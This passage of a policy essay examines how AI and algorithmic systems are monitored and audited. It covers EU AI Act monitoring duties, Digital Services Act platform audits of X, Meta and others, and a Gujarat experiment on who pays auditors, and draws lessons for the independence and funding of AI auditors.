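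Jean Feng and colleagues (2022) applied a cumulative-sum method to predictions themselves, using the example of an online calculator that estimates a patient's risk of nausea after surgery. With it, they detected that the calculator's estimates had become less accurate during the pandemic. This is closer to what Article 72 requires, but it is a single illustration based on past data, so it doesn't show how often the method would help a hospital in time.

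### Recalls and declining performance

Branden Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA with its recall records. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices whose makers reported no clinical testing were more likely to be recalled, which suggests that some of these faults were there from the start. Better testing before sale might have prevented them, whereas monitoring after sale could only have limited how long they caused harm.

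Recalls undercount failures because someone has to notice the problem first. Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's database of adverse events and found it inadequate for judging the safety of AI devices. Its forms are better suited to reporting a broken pump than a model that has become slightly less accurate for some patients. Incident reports under the AI Act could easily have the same weakness, since a tool that wrongly rejects one more applicant in a hundred may never produce an event that anyone recognises as serious.

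Good evidence shows that performance can decline. Sharon Davis and colleagues (2017) built seven models that predict kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals and followed them over nine years. All seven continued to rank patients well by risk, but they increasingly overestimated how high that risk was. A hospital that monitored only the ranking would have missed this, while doctors who relied on the predicted risks would have treated more and more people unnecessarily.

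Monitoring sometimes needs only a simple measure. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) studied a widely used sepsis warning system at 24 American hospitals in the first weeks of the pandemic. Alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. Staff could count the alerts without waiting to learn who had sepsis, and the University of Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

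The weekly chart in the CV example works because recruiters judge 400 CVs straight away. But an employer really wants to know whether the people the tool selected turned out to be good at their jobs, which may take a year to find out. A chart that needs nine weeks of bad results would then reveal a problem about 14 months after it started. By then the employer may have deleted the logs, since the Act only requires keeping them for six months. Providers whose outcomes take longer than that should require customers to keep logs until the outcomes are known, as far as data protection law allows.

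If a hiring tool rejects an excellent engineer, no performance review will reveal the mistake. The employer observes the performance only of applicants the tool selected, so its records can look excellent even if the tool rejects half of the best candidates.

A related problem arises in medical AI, where a correct warning looks like a false alarm if doctors act on it and prevent the harm. Feng and colleagues showed that monitoring only untreated patients can also mislead, because most of them are patients the system considered safe. Their method corrects for this under certain assumptions. In their simulations, faults could take longer to detect when doctors trusted the system too much.

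An employer can interview a small random share of the applicants that the tool rejected. A hospital has no remedy this easy, because it can't withhold treatment to test a prediction. If the tool rejects 5,000 people a year and the employer interviews 2% of them, it gets 100 cases it would otherwise miss. This takes some of the recruiters' time, and a few of those applicants will get jobs. The Act doesn't specifically require it, but a monitoring plan without something similar can't measure the tool's most harmful mistakes. Having recruiters re-read rejected CVs takes less time, but they may share the tool's biases, especially if it was trained on their past decisions.

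### Why most providers assess themselves

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it justified relying on self-assessment by saying that AI was changing quickly, regulation was at an early stage and "expertise for auditing is only now being accumulated". The final Act limits outside assessment, at least for an initial phase, on the further grounds that existing certifiers know product safety, while the uses in Annex III involve different risks.

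These reasons have some merit. Certifiers of AI management systems are still few, and some of their auditors need only a year of AI-related work. Outside assessment doesn't guarantee safety, since PIP sold its fraudulent breast implants with a notified body's approval. Inspecting the Lyon firm's tool before its launch could not have revealed the fault with parental leave, because it came in a later update.

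However, the argument about scarce expertise gets weaker with time. Since 2023, the EU has made the largest online platforms pay for an outside audit every year, so it evidently thinks auditors can learn to examine complex algorithms. The duties for hiring tools will start more than six years after the proposal.

Mökander and colleagues supported the Act overall but called for stronger safeguards on self-assessment and for verifiable criteria in place of vague concepts. Weak safeguards and vague criteria make each other worse, because a provider that defines "appropriate" accuracy and tests its own tool could approve almost anything without lying.

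Self-assessment can still work if providers expect an authority to check. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). But the Omnibus acknowledges that countries were late setting up their authorities. If those authorities wait for complaints, as New York's did, they will probably receive very few.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other uses in Annex III without a new law. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. Incident reports alone can't show how well self-assessment works, because a low number could mean either safe products or poor monitoring. Authorities could test it better by drawing sixty hiring tools at random from the EU database and repeating the providers' assessments. If they found no faulty assessments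 among the sixty, the share of faulty assessments among all registered hiring tools would probably be below about 5%, and the Commission would have a sound reason to leave the rules as they are.

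## Audits of large online platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an outside auditor every year, whereas the EU's AI Act will let most providers assess their own high-risk systems. The DSA auditors check how these companies run the algorithms that recommend posts, target advertisements and remove illegal content. The companies have had to publish the results since late 2024. The European Commission also investigates these companies, so outsiders can compare its conclusions with the auditors'.

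The audits cover services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists Meta, X, Google, TikTok, AliExpress and Pornhub among those the Commission has designated, and reports that the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026. The duties start four months after designation. If ChatGPT follows the first platforms' timetable, its first audit report will appear around early 2028.

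### The audit rules

Article 37 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, sets the conditions for independence. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The auditing firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous twelve months, and must promise not to sell any for twelve months after the audit. No firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The article sets no minimum term, so a platform can replace an auditor that criticises it after one year.

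*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds detailed rules for carrying out the audits. The auditor must give reasonable assurance, the higher of the two usual levels, and reach a separate conclusion on each duty.

The auditor starts by analysing the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) lists the three components in the draft regulation. Inherent risk is the chance that the platform would break the rule if it had no controls. Control risk is the chance that its controls fail to prevent or catch the breach, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Auditors conventionally multiply the three:

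audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

Suppose a platform has to explain to users why it removed their posts. The auditor estimates the inherent risk at 80% and the control risk at 50%, and will accept an audit risk of 5%. The detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 12.5%. If 5% of the explanations are faulty, the auditor needs a random sample of 41 to keep the chance of missing all the faulty ones below 12.5%. If the controls were worthless (a control risk of 100%), the auditor would need 55. The formula makes the reasoning clear, but the inherent and control risks are the auditor's own estimates, and an auditor who trusts the platform's controls too much will test too little.

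Auditors can test a platform's controls, its algorithms or both. For example, the DSA requires platforms to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. To test the controls, an auditor might check that someone reviews every change to that version. To test the algorithm, the auditor could open two new accounts, use one only for football and the other only for gardening, switch both to the unprofiled feed and compare the first hundred posts. If the football account gets forty posts about football and the gardening account gets five, the feed is probably still using their histories. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of the first audits of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, recommends more auditing of the algorithms themselves.

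Each conclusion is positive, positive with comments (the platform complies but could improve) or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. This is a very strict rule for a law with so many duties. If a platform had 75 duties and an independent 97% chance of passing each one, its chance of avoiding a negative opinion would be only

0.97^75 ≈ 0.10.

The overall opinion is therefore the same for a platform with one late notification as for one that ignores half of its obligations. Readers have to look at the individual conclusions to tell them apart.

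If the auditor recommends changes, the platform has a month to respond in an "audit implementation report". It may reject a recommendation but must explain why. According to EUR-Lex, the platform must publish the audit within three months of its completion. This makes DSA audits more transparent than ISO/IEC 42001 certification, where the audit report stays confidential.

### Results since 2024

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, as Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports. FTI Consulting, a firm that also does forensic and litigation work, audited X. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the conclusions from the first two rounds:

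| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Positive conclusions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative conclusions | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that every audit in the first round except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. In the second round, 19 services received a negative overall opinion. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Stripchat, a pornography site, received the only fully positive opinion. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. Temu and XNXX had not published their reports by December 2025.

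KPMG, which audits some of these platforms, calls the trend a steady improvement, but its percentages probably overstate the progress. The three shares for each year add up to 100%, so they must exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. If one auditor finds a breach and the next declines to reach a conclusion, as happened at X, the share of negatives falls even though the platform hasn't changed.

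The figures for individual services can also mislead. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service. Its 2025 auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that conclusion to every duty in the article. One failure in an article with six duties could therefore count as six failures.

The audits are most useful where the law is specific. Platforms must promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. In 2025, auditors found that 43% of the services failed this duty, up from 15% the year before. This failure matters for accountability because people who never hear about a decision can't appeal against it.

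Platforms did better on recommender systems. Negative conclusions on the relevant duties fell from between 13% and 25% in 2024 to zero, though many platforms still gave too little detail about how their algorithms weigh different factors. No platform's controls over these systems were good enough for the auditor to rely on them without also testing results.

Liberties, a European civil liberties group, compared the platforms' own risk reports from the two years and found "no meaningful evolution" in how the platforms describe and address threats to elections and public debate. The better audit results are consistent with this finding if the platforms mainly improved their paperwork.

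The third round of reports is still coming out. Scott and Jahangir (2026) noted in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* on 1 December that some were missing. FTI has again found that Pornhub fails to protect minors. Pornhub refuses to verify the age of every visitor, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites, but FTI rejected this argument. Scott and Jahangir have also built a searchable library of the reports, which would not be possible for SOC 2 reports, and anyone can connect it to an AI assistant.

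### Two auditors and one duty

Article 34 requires each platform to assess "systemic risks" every year, including risks to fundamental rights, elections and public health. The platform must also do so before it launches anything likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Each assessment must cover how the platform's recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affect the risks. EY audited Google Search against this article in 2024, and FTI audited X.

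FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) treats the factors listed in the law as criteria. FTI looked for an analysis of each factor in X's risk assessment and concluded that the assessment was not rigorous enough. X had not fully assessed each of its recommender systems. It told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but it couldn't produce the document. X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy leaves some borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X presented the policy only as a way to reduce risk, while FTI expected X to consider whether leaving the posts up also created risk.

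EY took a more cautious approach in its audit of Google Search. According to Albert, it recommended that Google write a clearer internal policy on when a new feature calls for an extra risk assessment. KPMG and Deloitte made similar recommendations to AliExpress and Booking.com. None of these auditors concluded that a platform should have assessed a particular feature but hadn't, because they would have had to decide what counts as a "critical" impact. X was the only service in the first round to receive negative conclusions on its risk duties.

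These results are poor evidence that Google assesses its risks better than X does, though it may well do so. FTI checked whether the analysis covered what the law lists, while EY's recommendation concerned whether staff had a procedure to follow. If the two firms had swapped clients, both platforms might have received different conclusions.

The auditors used different professional standards. BDO, which audited X in 2025, followed ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard. FTI followed guidelines from ISACA, an association of information technology auditors. It wrote its own definition of reasonable assurance, as less than a guarantee but "considered adequate given the likely benefits achieved". ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to reduce the risk of error to an acceptably low level, whereas FTI's definition lets the auditor stop when further work no longer seems worthwhile, which could be much sooner.

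Audits of simpler duties have the same problem. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared audits of eight platforms on whether users can label their own posts as advertising, and found that the auditors varied significantly in how they documented compliance. KPMG also found that many reports don't consistently explain how the auditor tested each duty. A reader who sees "positive" for two platforms often can't tell whether their auditors did comparable work.

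### X rejects the findings and changes its auditor

X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. According to Albert, X's implementation report gave three reasons: the Commission was already investigating, the law's meaning was uncertain, and the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. These are reasons to be cautious about an expensive redesign, but they don't explain why X couldn't assess each recommender system in the meantime, since the law explicitly requires platforms to consider these systems.

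X then hired BDO. Only one other service, AliExpress, changed auditors between the first two rounds. Changing auditors can help protect independence, and some other EU laws require it for that reason. But BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an association of large accounting firms that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises its members that they should often decline to reach a conclusion on a duty if the Commission is already investigating the platform for breaching it. X could therefore expect BDO not to make the findings X disliked most.

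BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 duties:

- For 51, BDO's conclusion was positive or positive with comments.
- For 14, X reported that no relevant case had arisen, so BDO checked only the design of its procedures.
- For 10, BDO reached no conclusion because the Commission had opened formal proceedings.

The second group includes the duty to suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal content. It is surprising that a platform with tens of millions of European users had no such case in ten months, particularly as FTI had mentioned such suspensions the year before. An auditor with doubts could have sampled accounts with several removed posts and checked whether any qualified for suspension.

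BDO called its overall opinion negative but explained that it would have been "positive with comments" if not for the ten untested duties. Under the rule BDO quotes, an overall opinion is negative when at least one conclusion is negative, but BDO reached no negative conclusions. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion in the same situation. A negative opinion can therefore mean either that a platform broke the law or that its auditor did not test some duties.

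BDO was more favourable than FTI on several duties that both firms assessed. FTI had found that X lacked sufficient controls to protect minors and didn't keep the documents behind its risk assessments for the required three years. A year later, BDO found no breach of either duty. X may have fixed both problems, or BDO may have applied an easier test. It isn't possible to tell from the conclusions alone which explanation is right.

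### Whether auditors should wait for the Commission

In the first round, auditors declined to conclude whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had met their risk duties. They argued that the Commission might hold important evidence they hadn't seen. Albert suspects they also worry about legal liability if they approve something the Commission later condemns.

The argument about evidence has some merit. When the Commission opens proceedings, the auditor learns that a body with stronger powers suspects a breach, and issuing a clean conclusion without knowing why would be reckless. But the auditor could test more thoroughly and state what evidence it lacked. FTI did reach conclusions on X's duties while the Commission was investigating them. Albert cites Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the law even allows auditors to decline on this ground.

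BDO wrote that it didn't have enough documentation on the reasons for the Commission's proceedings. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) shows that X had received detailed preliminary findings on three of the duties in July 2024, over a year before BDO finished its audit. Confidentiality may have limited what X could share, but one of the three duties is to maintain a searchable public archive of advertisements, and BDO could have tested that by searching the archive itself.

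If auditors always withhold their conclusions until the Commission finishes investigating, a platform under investigation gets a lighter audit than one the Commission has no reason to suspect. The missing conclusions also concern the most important duties. In the 2025 round, auditors reached no conclusion on the main risk duties for almost a fifth of the services. Risk assessment and mitigation was the most common subject of the 58 formal requests for information that the Commission had sent platforms by January 2026.

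### The Commission's findings on X and Meta

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching three duties, its first fine under the DSA. X's auditors had assessed the same duties differently:

| Duty | FTI Consulting, 2024 | BDO, 2025 | European Commission, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't deceive users through the design of the site | Controls against deceptive design were insufficient | No conclusion | Breach: the "verified" checkmark misleads users |
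| Keep a searchable public archive of advertisements | Compliant, but the search function needs improvement | No conclusion | Breach: the archive isn't searchable or reliable, and software can't query it directly |
| Give researchers access to public data | Not covered in the summary of findings | No conclusion | Breach: X's rules and procedures obstruct researchers |

The auditors mostly failed to find what the Commission found. FTI came closest on deceptive design, because it noticed that X had no proper process for preventing it. But an auditor looking for a missing procedure can overlook a deceptive feature that every user sees. FTI didn't identify the checkmark, which used to mean that Twitter had verified who owned an account and which X now sells to subscribers.

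FTI and the Commission disagreed more directly about the advertising archive. FTI saw that searching was impractical and recommended changes, but it still concluded that X complied. It finished its audit six weeks after the Commission had sent X its preliminary findings of a breach. Both saw similar weaknesses but reached different conclusions, as one would expect when the law doesn't define how well a search tool has to work. X then cited the independent audit's lenient conclusion in its defence, but the Commission rejected the argument. According to the Irish Examiner's *Irish arm of Elon Musk's X records loss of €240.5m*, X intends to challenge the decision in court.

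This comparison is a little unfair to FTI. The Commission spent two years on a few of X's duties, while FTI had just over five months to audit nearly all of them. FTI also noted that it could collect less evidence in some areas because of X's concerns about confidential information. Its audit criticised X's handling of systemic risk, which is the more serious problem. The Commission had still not ruled on that when it imposed the fine, so FTI may yet prove right about it.

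The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, describes a more recent case involving scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which use AI-generated images of public figures. Users saw these advertisements billions of times. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not assessed the risk properly or acted effectively against it, and that the risk remained largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta can still respond, and the Commission could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover in a final decision.

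EY had audited Facebook and Instagram in 2024, but gave no conclusion on risk assessment or mitigation because the Commission had opened its investigation that April. In 2025, the two services were again among those with the most missing conclusions. The public therefore got no warning from the audits about a problem that lasted for years. An auditor could have looked for it without the Commission's files, for example by sampling the scam advertisements that users had reported and checking how long Meta left them up.

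### The missing benchmarks

Auditors complain that the DSA requires platforms to manage risks without specifying how well they must do it. There is no accepted measure of a platform's effect on public debate, for example, so platforms set their own benchmarks. X's management told its auditor, BDO, that management was responsible for interpreting the law and developing benchmarks where needed. BDO warned that different acceptable benchmarks "can result in materially different measurements".

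Suppose one platform aims to handle reports of illegal content within a day and does so 90% of the time, while another allows itself a week and meets that target 99% of the time. An auditor who relies on each platform's own benchmark may criticise the first and approve the second, even if the first is much faster. If the benchmarks are disclosed, readers can at least see that the second platform set itself an easier target. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), from the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, lists the disclosure of such benchmarks among the useful features of the first audits.

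The auditors' complaint is fair for systemic risk, but it doesn't justify all of their caution. They can check, as FTI did, whether a platform analysed each factor the law lists, which requires no numerical benchmark. They can also criticise a benchmark the client has chosen, because a firm that accepts whatever target its client sets adds little to the client's own statement.

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, in which it rejected the common practice of simply asking users their age. The guidelines aren't binding, but Scott and Jahangir report that most companies now compare their own practices with them. Pornhub, however, still doesn't check visitors' ages across its site after two negative audit conclusions in a row. Auditors can't impose penalties, so a platform that is willing to publish a bad result can continue as before until the Commission acts.

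*Doing Audits Right?* (2025) considers a more direct measure for illegal content, based on sampling posts and analysing them under the law. An auditor could draw 1,000 posts at random from those that users had reported, and ask lawyers which were illegal. If the lawyers identified 300 illegal posts and the platform had left 45 of them online, it would have missed 15%. Another auditor could calculate the same figure for a competitor, and users could compare the two.

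The figure would depend on which country's law the lawyers applied. FTI found that when X confirms a post is illegal in the country selected by the person who reported it, X doesn't check whether the post is also illegal elsewhere in the EU. Lawyers would also disagree about some posts, especially possible hate speech. Auditors would need common rules on which countries to cover, how to draw the sample and how to settle disagreements. The Commission could add these rules to its delegated regulation without asking the EU's legislators for a new law.

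## An experiment in Gujarat on who pays the auditor

Even with common rules on sampling, each online platform would still choose and pay its own auditor, as do employers in New York, holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and companies that want a SOC 2 report. Critics suspect that this makes auditors lenient, but that is hard to test because outsiders rarely know what an honest auditor would have found. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Working with the state's pollution regulator, they changed how half of a group of factories got their auditors, then had other people remeasure the same chimneys and drains.

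### The usual system

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. An auditor visits three times, for about a day each time, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the regulator. Under the usual system, the plant picked and paid the auditor. The state's High Court had added safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI law. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

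Even so, hardly anybody trusted the results. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

### What the researchers changed

The researchers drew lots among 633 small and medium-sized plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They then removed plants that turned out not to need an audit, which left 233 under a new system and 240 under the usual one. Most were textile factories. For the audits of 2009 and 2010, the new system worked like this:

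- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

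Repeating one reading in five is a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If the colleges decide independently for each reading whether to repeat it, the chance that they repeat none of an auditor's ten falsified readings is only 0.8^10 ≈ 11%.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the usual system, where auditors had not expected to be checked.

### Readings just under the limit

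Gujarat limited particles in chimney smoke to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of that limit, and only 7% were above it. The colleges found 19% of the plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the colleges' readings didn't. The cluster alone wouldn't prove that anyone lied, since plants may clean their smoke just enough to pass, to save money, or the government may have chosen a limit that most plants can barely meet. In either case, though, the colleges would have found the same cluster. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. That makes sense if auditors were inventing numbers, since a figure slightly under the limit attracts little attention and costs less than properly documenting a very low one.

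Staged visits probably explain little of the gap. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could have run its filters for the auditor and switched them off before the colleges arrived. The readings would then differ even if the auditor reported honestly. But plants under the new system could also do this, and had more reason to. Their auditors' readings were still much closer to the colleges'.

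Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants assigned to them at random, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors put 39% of the particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% for the colleges.

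### Less pollution from the worst plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the small difference in air pollution could be due to chance. The estimated reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

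The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. This fits the way the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants cut pollution when an accurate report of it was likely to bring a severe penalty. Accurate reports would have less effect in New York, where the hiring law has no pass mark and the city seldom looked for violations.

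The new system also didn't increase participation. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, even though the regulator could close them for it.

### Four changes in one package

Every plant under the new system received all the changes together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of who pays. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

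The bonus for accuracy is a partial exception because it started a year after the other changes. Reported pollution then rose by 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new system, relative to the others. The bonus probably caused this, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing, so something else may have changed that year.

In 2015 Gujarat introduced random assignment of auditors across the state. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so officials can't influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed price. The state evidently thought it mattered more to stop plants from choosing their auditor and bargaining over the fee than to stop them from paying it. That seems a reasonable guess, though nobody has tested this version in an experiment. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since adopted random assignment in national rules, which leave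 fees to later guidelines. The same rules also mention audits assigned by a project's owner, so companies may keep some choice.

### Enron, Wirecard and the reforms that followed

Financial auditors have more professional training and more to lose than Gujarat's pollution auditors, but they have also approved false reports for paying clients. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for other services to the company. Enron collapsed the following year after admitting it had overstated its profits for several years.

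The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and put a committee of the company's directors in charge of hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wanted companies to be required to change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't require it.

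Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after EY, which had approved its accounts for years, could not confirm that €1.9 billion existed. The Financial Times reported that for more than three years EY had not asked a bank in Singapore directly about money that Wirecard claimed to hold there. EY could have checked Wirecard's claim by writing to the bank. Germany then barred firms from auditing the same listed company for more than ten years and restricted the other services they can sell to it. It also raised the cap on an auditor's liability to a listed client from €4 million to €16 million for ordinary negligence, and removed the cap for gross negligence. Companies in both Germany and India still pay their own auditors.

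### What the inspectors found

PCAOB inspectors review a selection of each large firm's audits every year. They record a serious deficiency, known as a Part I.A finding, when the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* and Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, give the combined rates for Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC:

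| Inspection year | Audits with serious deficiencies |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Other auditors did much worse. Flook reports 2025 rates of 34% for BDO's American firm and 33% for Grant Thornton. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

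The latest improvement may not be entirely real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that random variation would produce such a large fall only once in 14,000 times, and estimates that the rate would have been between 14% and 17% if earlier progress had continued. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation. The auditors may have improved, or the inspectors may have become more lenient. The SEC had recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The post suggests that the board or the SEC removed some findings, but concedes that this is speculation because the process is confidential. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from a body that represents audit firms, credits the firms with "meaningful progress". The high rates at BDO and Grant Thornton show that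 inspectors weren't lenient with everyone, but they don't rule out favouritism towards the four largest firms.

These figures also come mostly from examining the auditor's work, whereas the colleges in Gujarat repeated the chimney readings themselves. The PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong, so the inspection rates can't show how often auditors approve false accounts.

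### Choosing and paying AI auditors

South Korea has gone further than the United States or Germany by having a public body assign auditors. Under a system introduced in 2019, a company chooses its auditor for six years, and then the regulator appoints one for three. Kim and Kim found that such appointments were associated with better financial reporting, judged mainly by how much companies artificially smoothed their profits. The study isn't an experiment, so other differences between companies might explain the result. But the system does operate on a large scale. According to Asia Business Daily's *FSS Issues Advance Notification of Auditor Designations to 1,230 Companies*, the regulator notified that many companies that it would appoint their auditors for the 2026 fiscal year, though the figure includes other kinds of appointment.

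Korean companies complain that they have to pay whatever the appointed audit firm asks. The average audit fee more than doubled between 2017 and 2021, Asia Business Daily reports, though new standards for audit hours also contributed. Gujarat avoided this problem by fixing the fee, and a law that assigned auditors to AI companies should also fix their fees.

*Frontier AI Auditing* lists several ways to pay AI auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit. The money could come from a pool run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, insurers, or business customers in high-risk fields. The paper describes insurers and regulators as especially promising but doesn't recommend a single option. Two of its many co-authors work for the insurer AIUC, and others work for organisations that assess AI models, so some of them could benefit from the proposals.

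The market for auditing the most advanced AI is tiny, so it is harder for auditors to be financially independent. Accountants often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to independence. An auditor that served only five developers, each paying the same, would get 20% of its fees from each. Random assignment and pooled fees would help, because no developer could punish an auditor by switching to another. A regulator would also have to repeat more of the audits. If it repeated one in five, an auditor who went easy on two clients would have a 64% chance of avoiding detection. With so few audits, the regulator might as well repeat them all.

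Auditors paid from pooled fees still depend on developers for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that assessors may soften their criticism because they need a developer's cooperation to examine its next model. To prevent this, a law would have to guarantee auditors access as well as payment.

### Advice, liability and an audit standards board

Banning auditors from selling advice to the companies they audit is sensible and easy to do, and ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers and DSA auditors already face versions of this rule. But a ban wouldn't be enough, because the audit fee itself can tempt auditors to lie. Auditors in Gujarat filed false reports to keep fees of a few hundred dollars. Registering auditors, as in California, doesn't by itself remove that temptation either.

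Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful if an injured person can prove that the auditor was careless, but it can also scare off good auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that a small audit organisation may refuse to examine the riskiest systems if one lawsuit could ruin it. The paper proposes limited legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice, as long as the auditor or the developer remains liable for harm. Germany's distinction between ordinary and gross negligence would be a useful model. It would limit claims against an auditor who tested carefully and missed something, but would not protect one who signed without testing.

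Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, propose a permanent body to write and update the rules for AI audits. They argue that fixed standards go out of date too quickly. ChatGPT, for example, got a new underlying model, the ability to interpret images and a built-in image generator in less than a year. They also warn that companies can learn the tests in advance, citing OpenAI's undisclosed access to many questions and answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The board would look at how developers build models and whether staff take safety seriously, as well as at the finished models.

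AI auditors need better criteria, but a board that only wrote standards would not have helped in Gujarat, where auditors had a numerical limit and a standard way to measure pollution and still misreported it. A board would also need the power to check auditors' work and stop bad auditors from practising. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that such a body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This would be closer to Gujarat's repeat measurements than a review of the first auditor's files.

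### What a second auditor can measure again

Some claims about AI are easier to recheck than pollution readings. A plant's emissions can change in the ten days between two visits, but a second auditor can recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratio from the same records. A regulator could therefore fairly cut the first auditor's pay for getting the ratio wrong.

Safety tests are harder to repeat. In the earlier example, testers got a shopping agent to leak private data three times in 1,000 attempts. Suppose a second team gets 40 leaks. The first team may have lied, or the second may have thought of better attacks. To tell these apart, the second team could rerun the first team's prompts before trying its own, provided the developer has kept the tested version and its settings available. Results normally vary somewhat between runs, so a small difference wouldn't be evidence of dishonesty.

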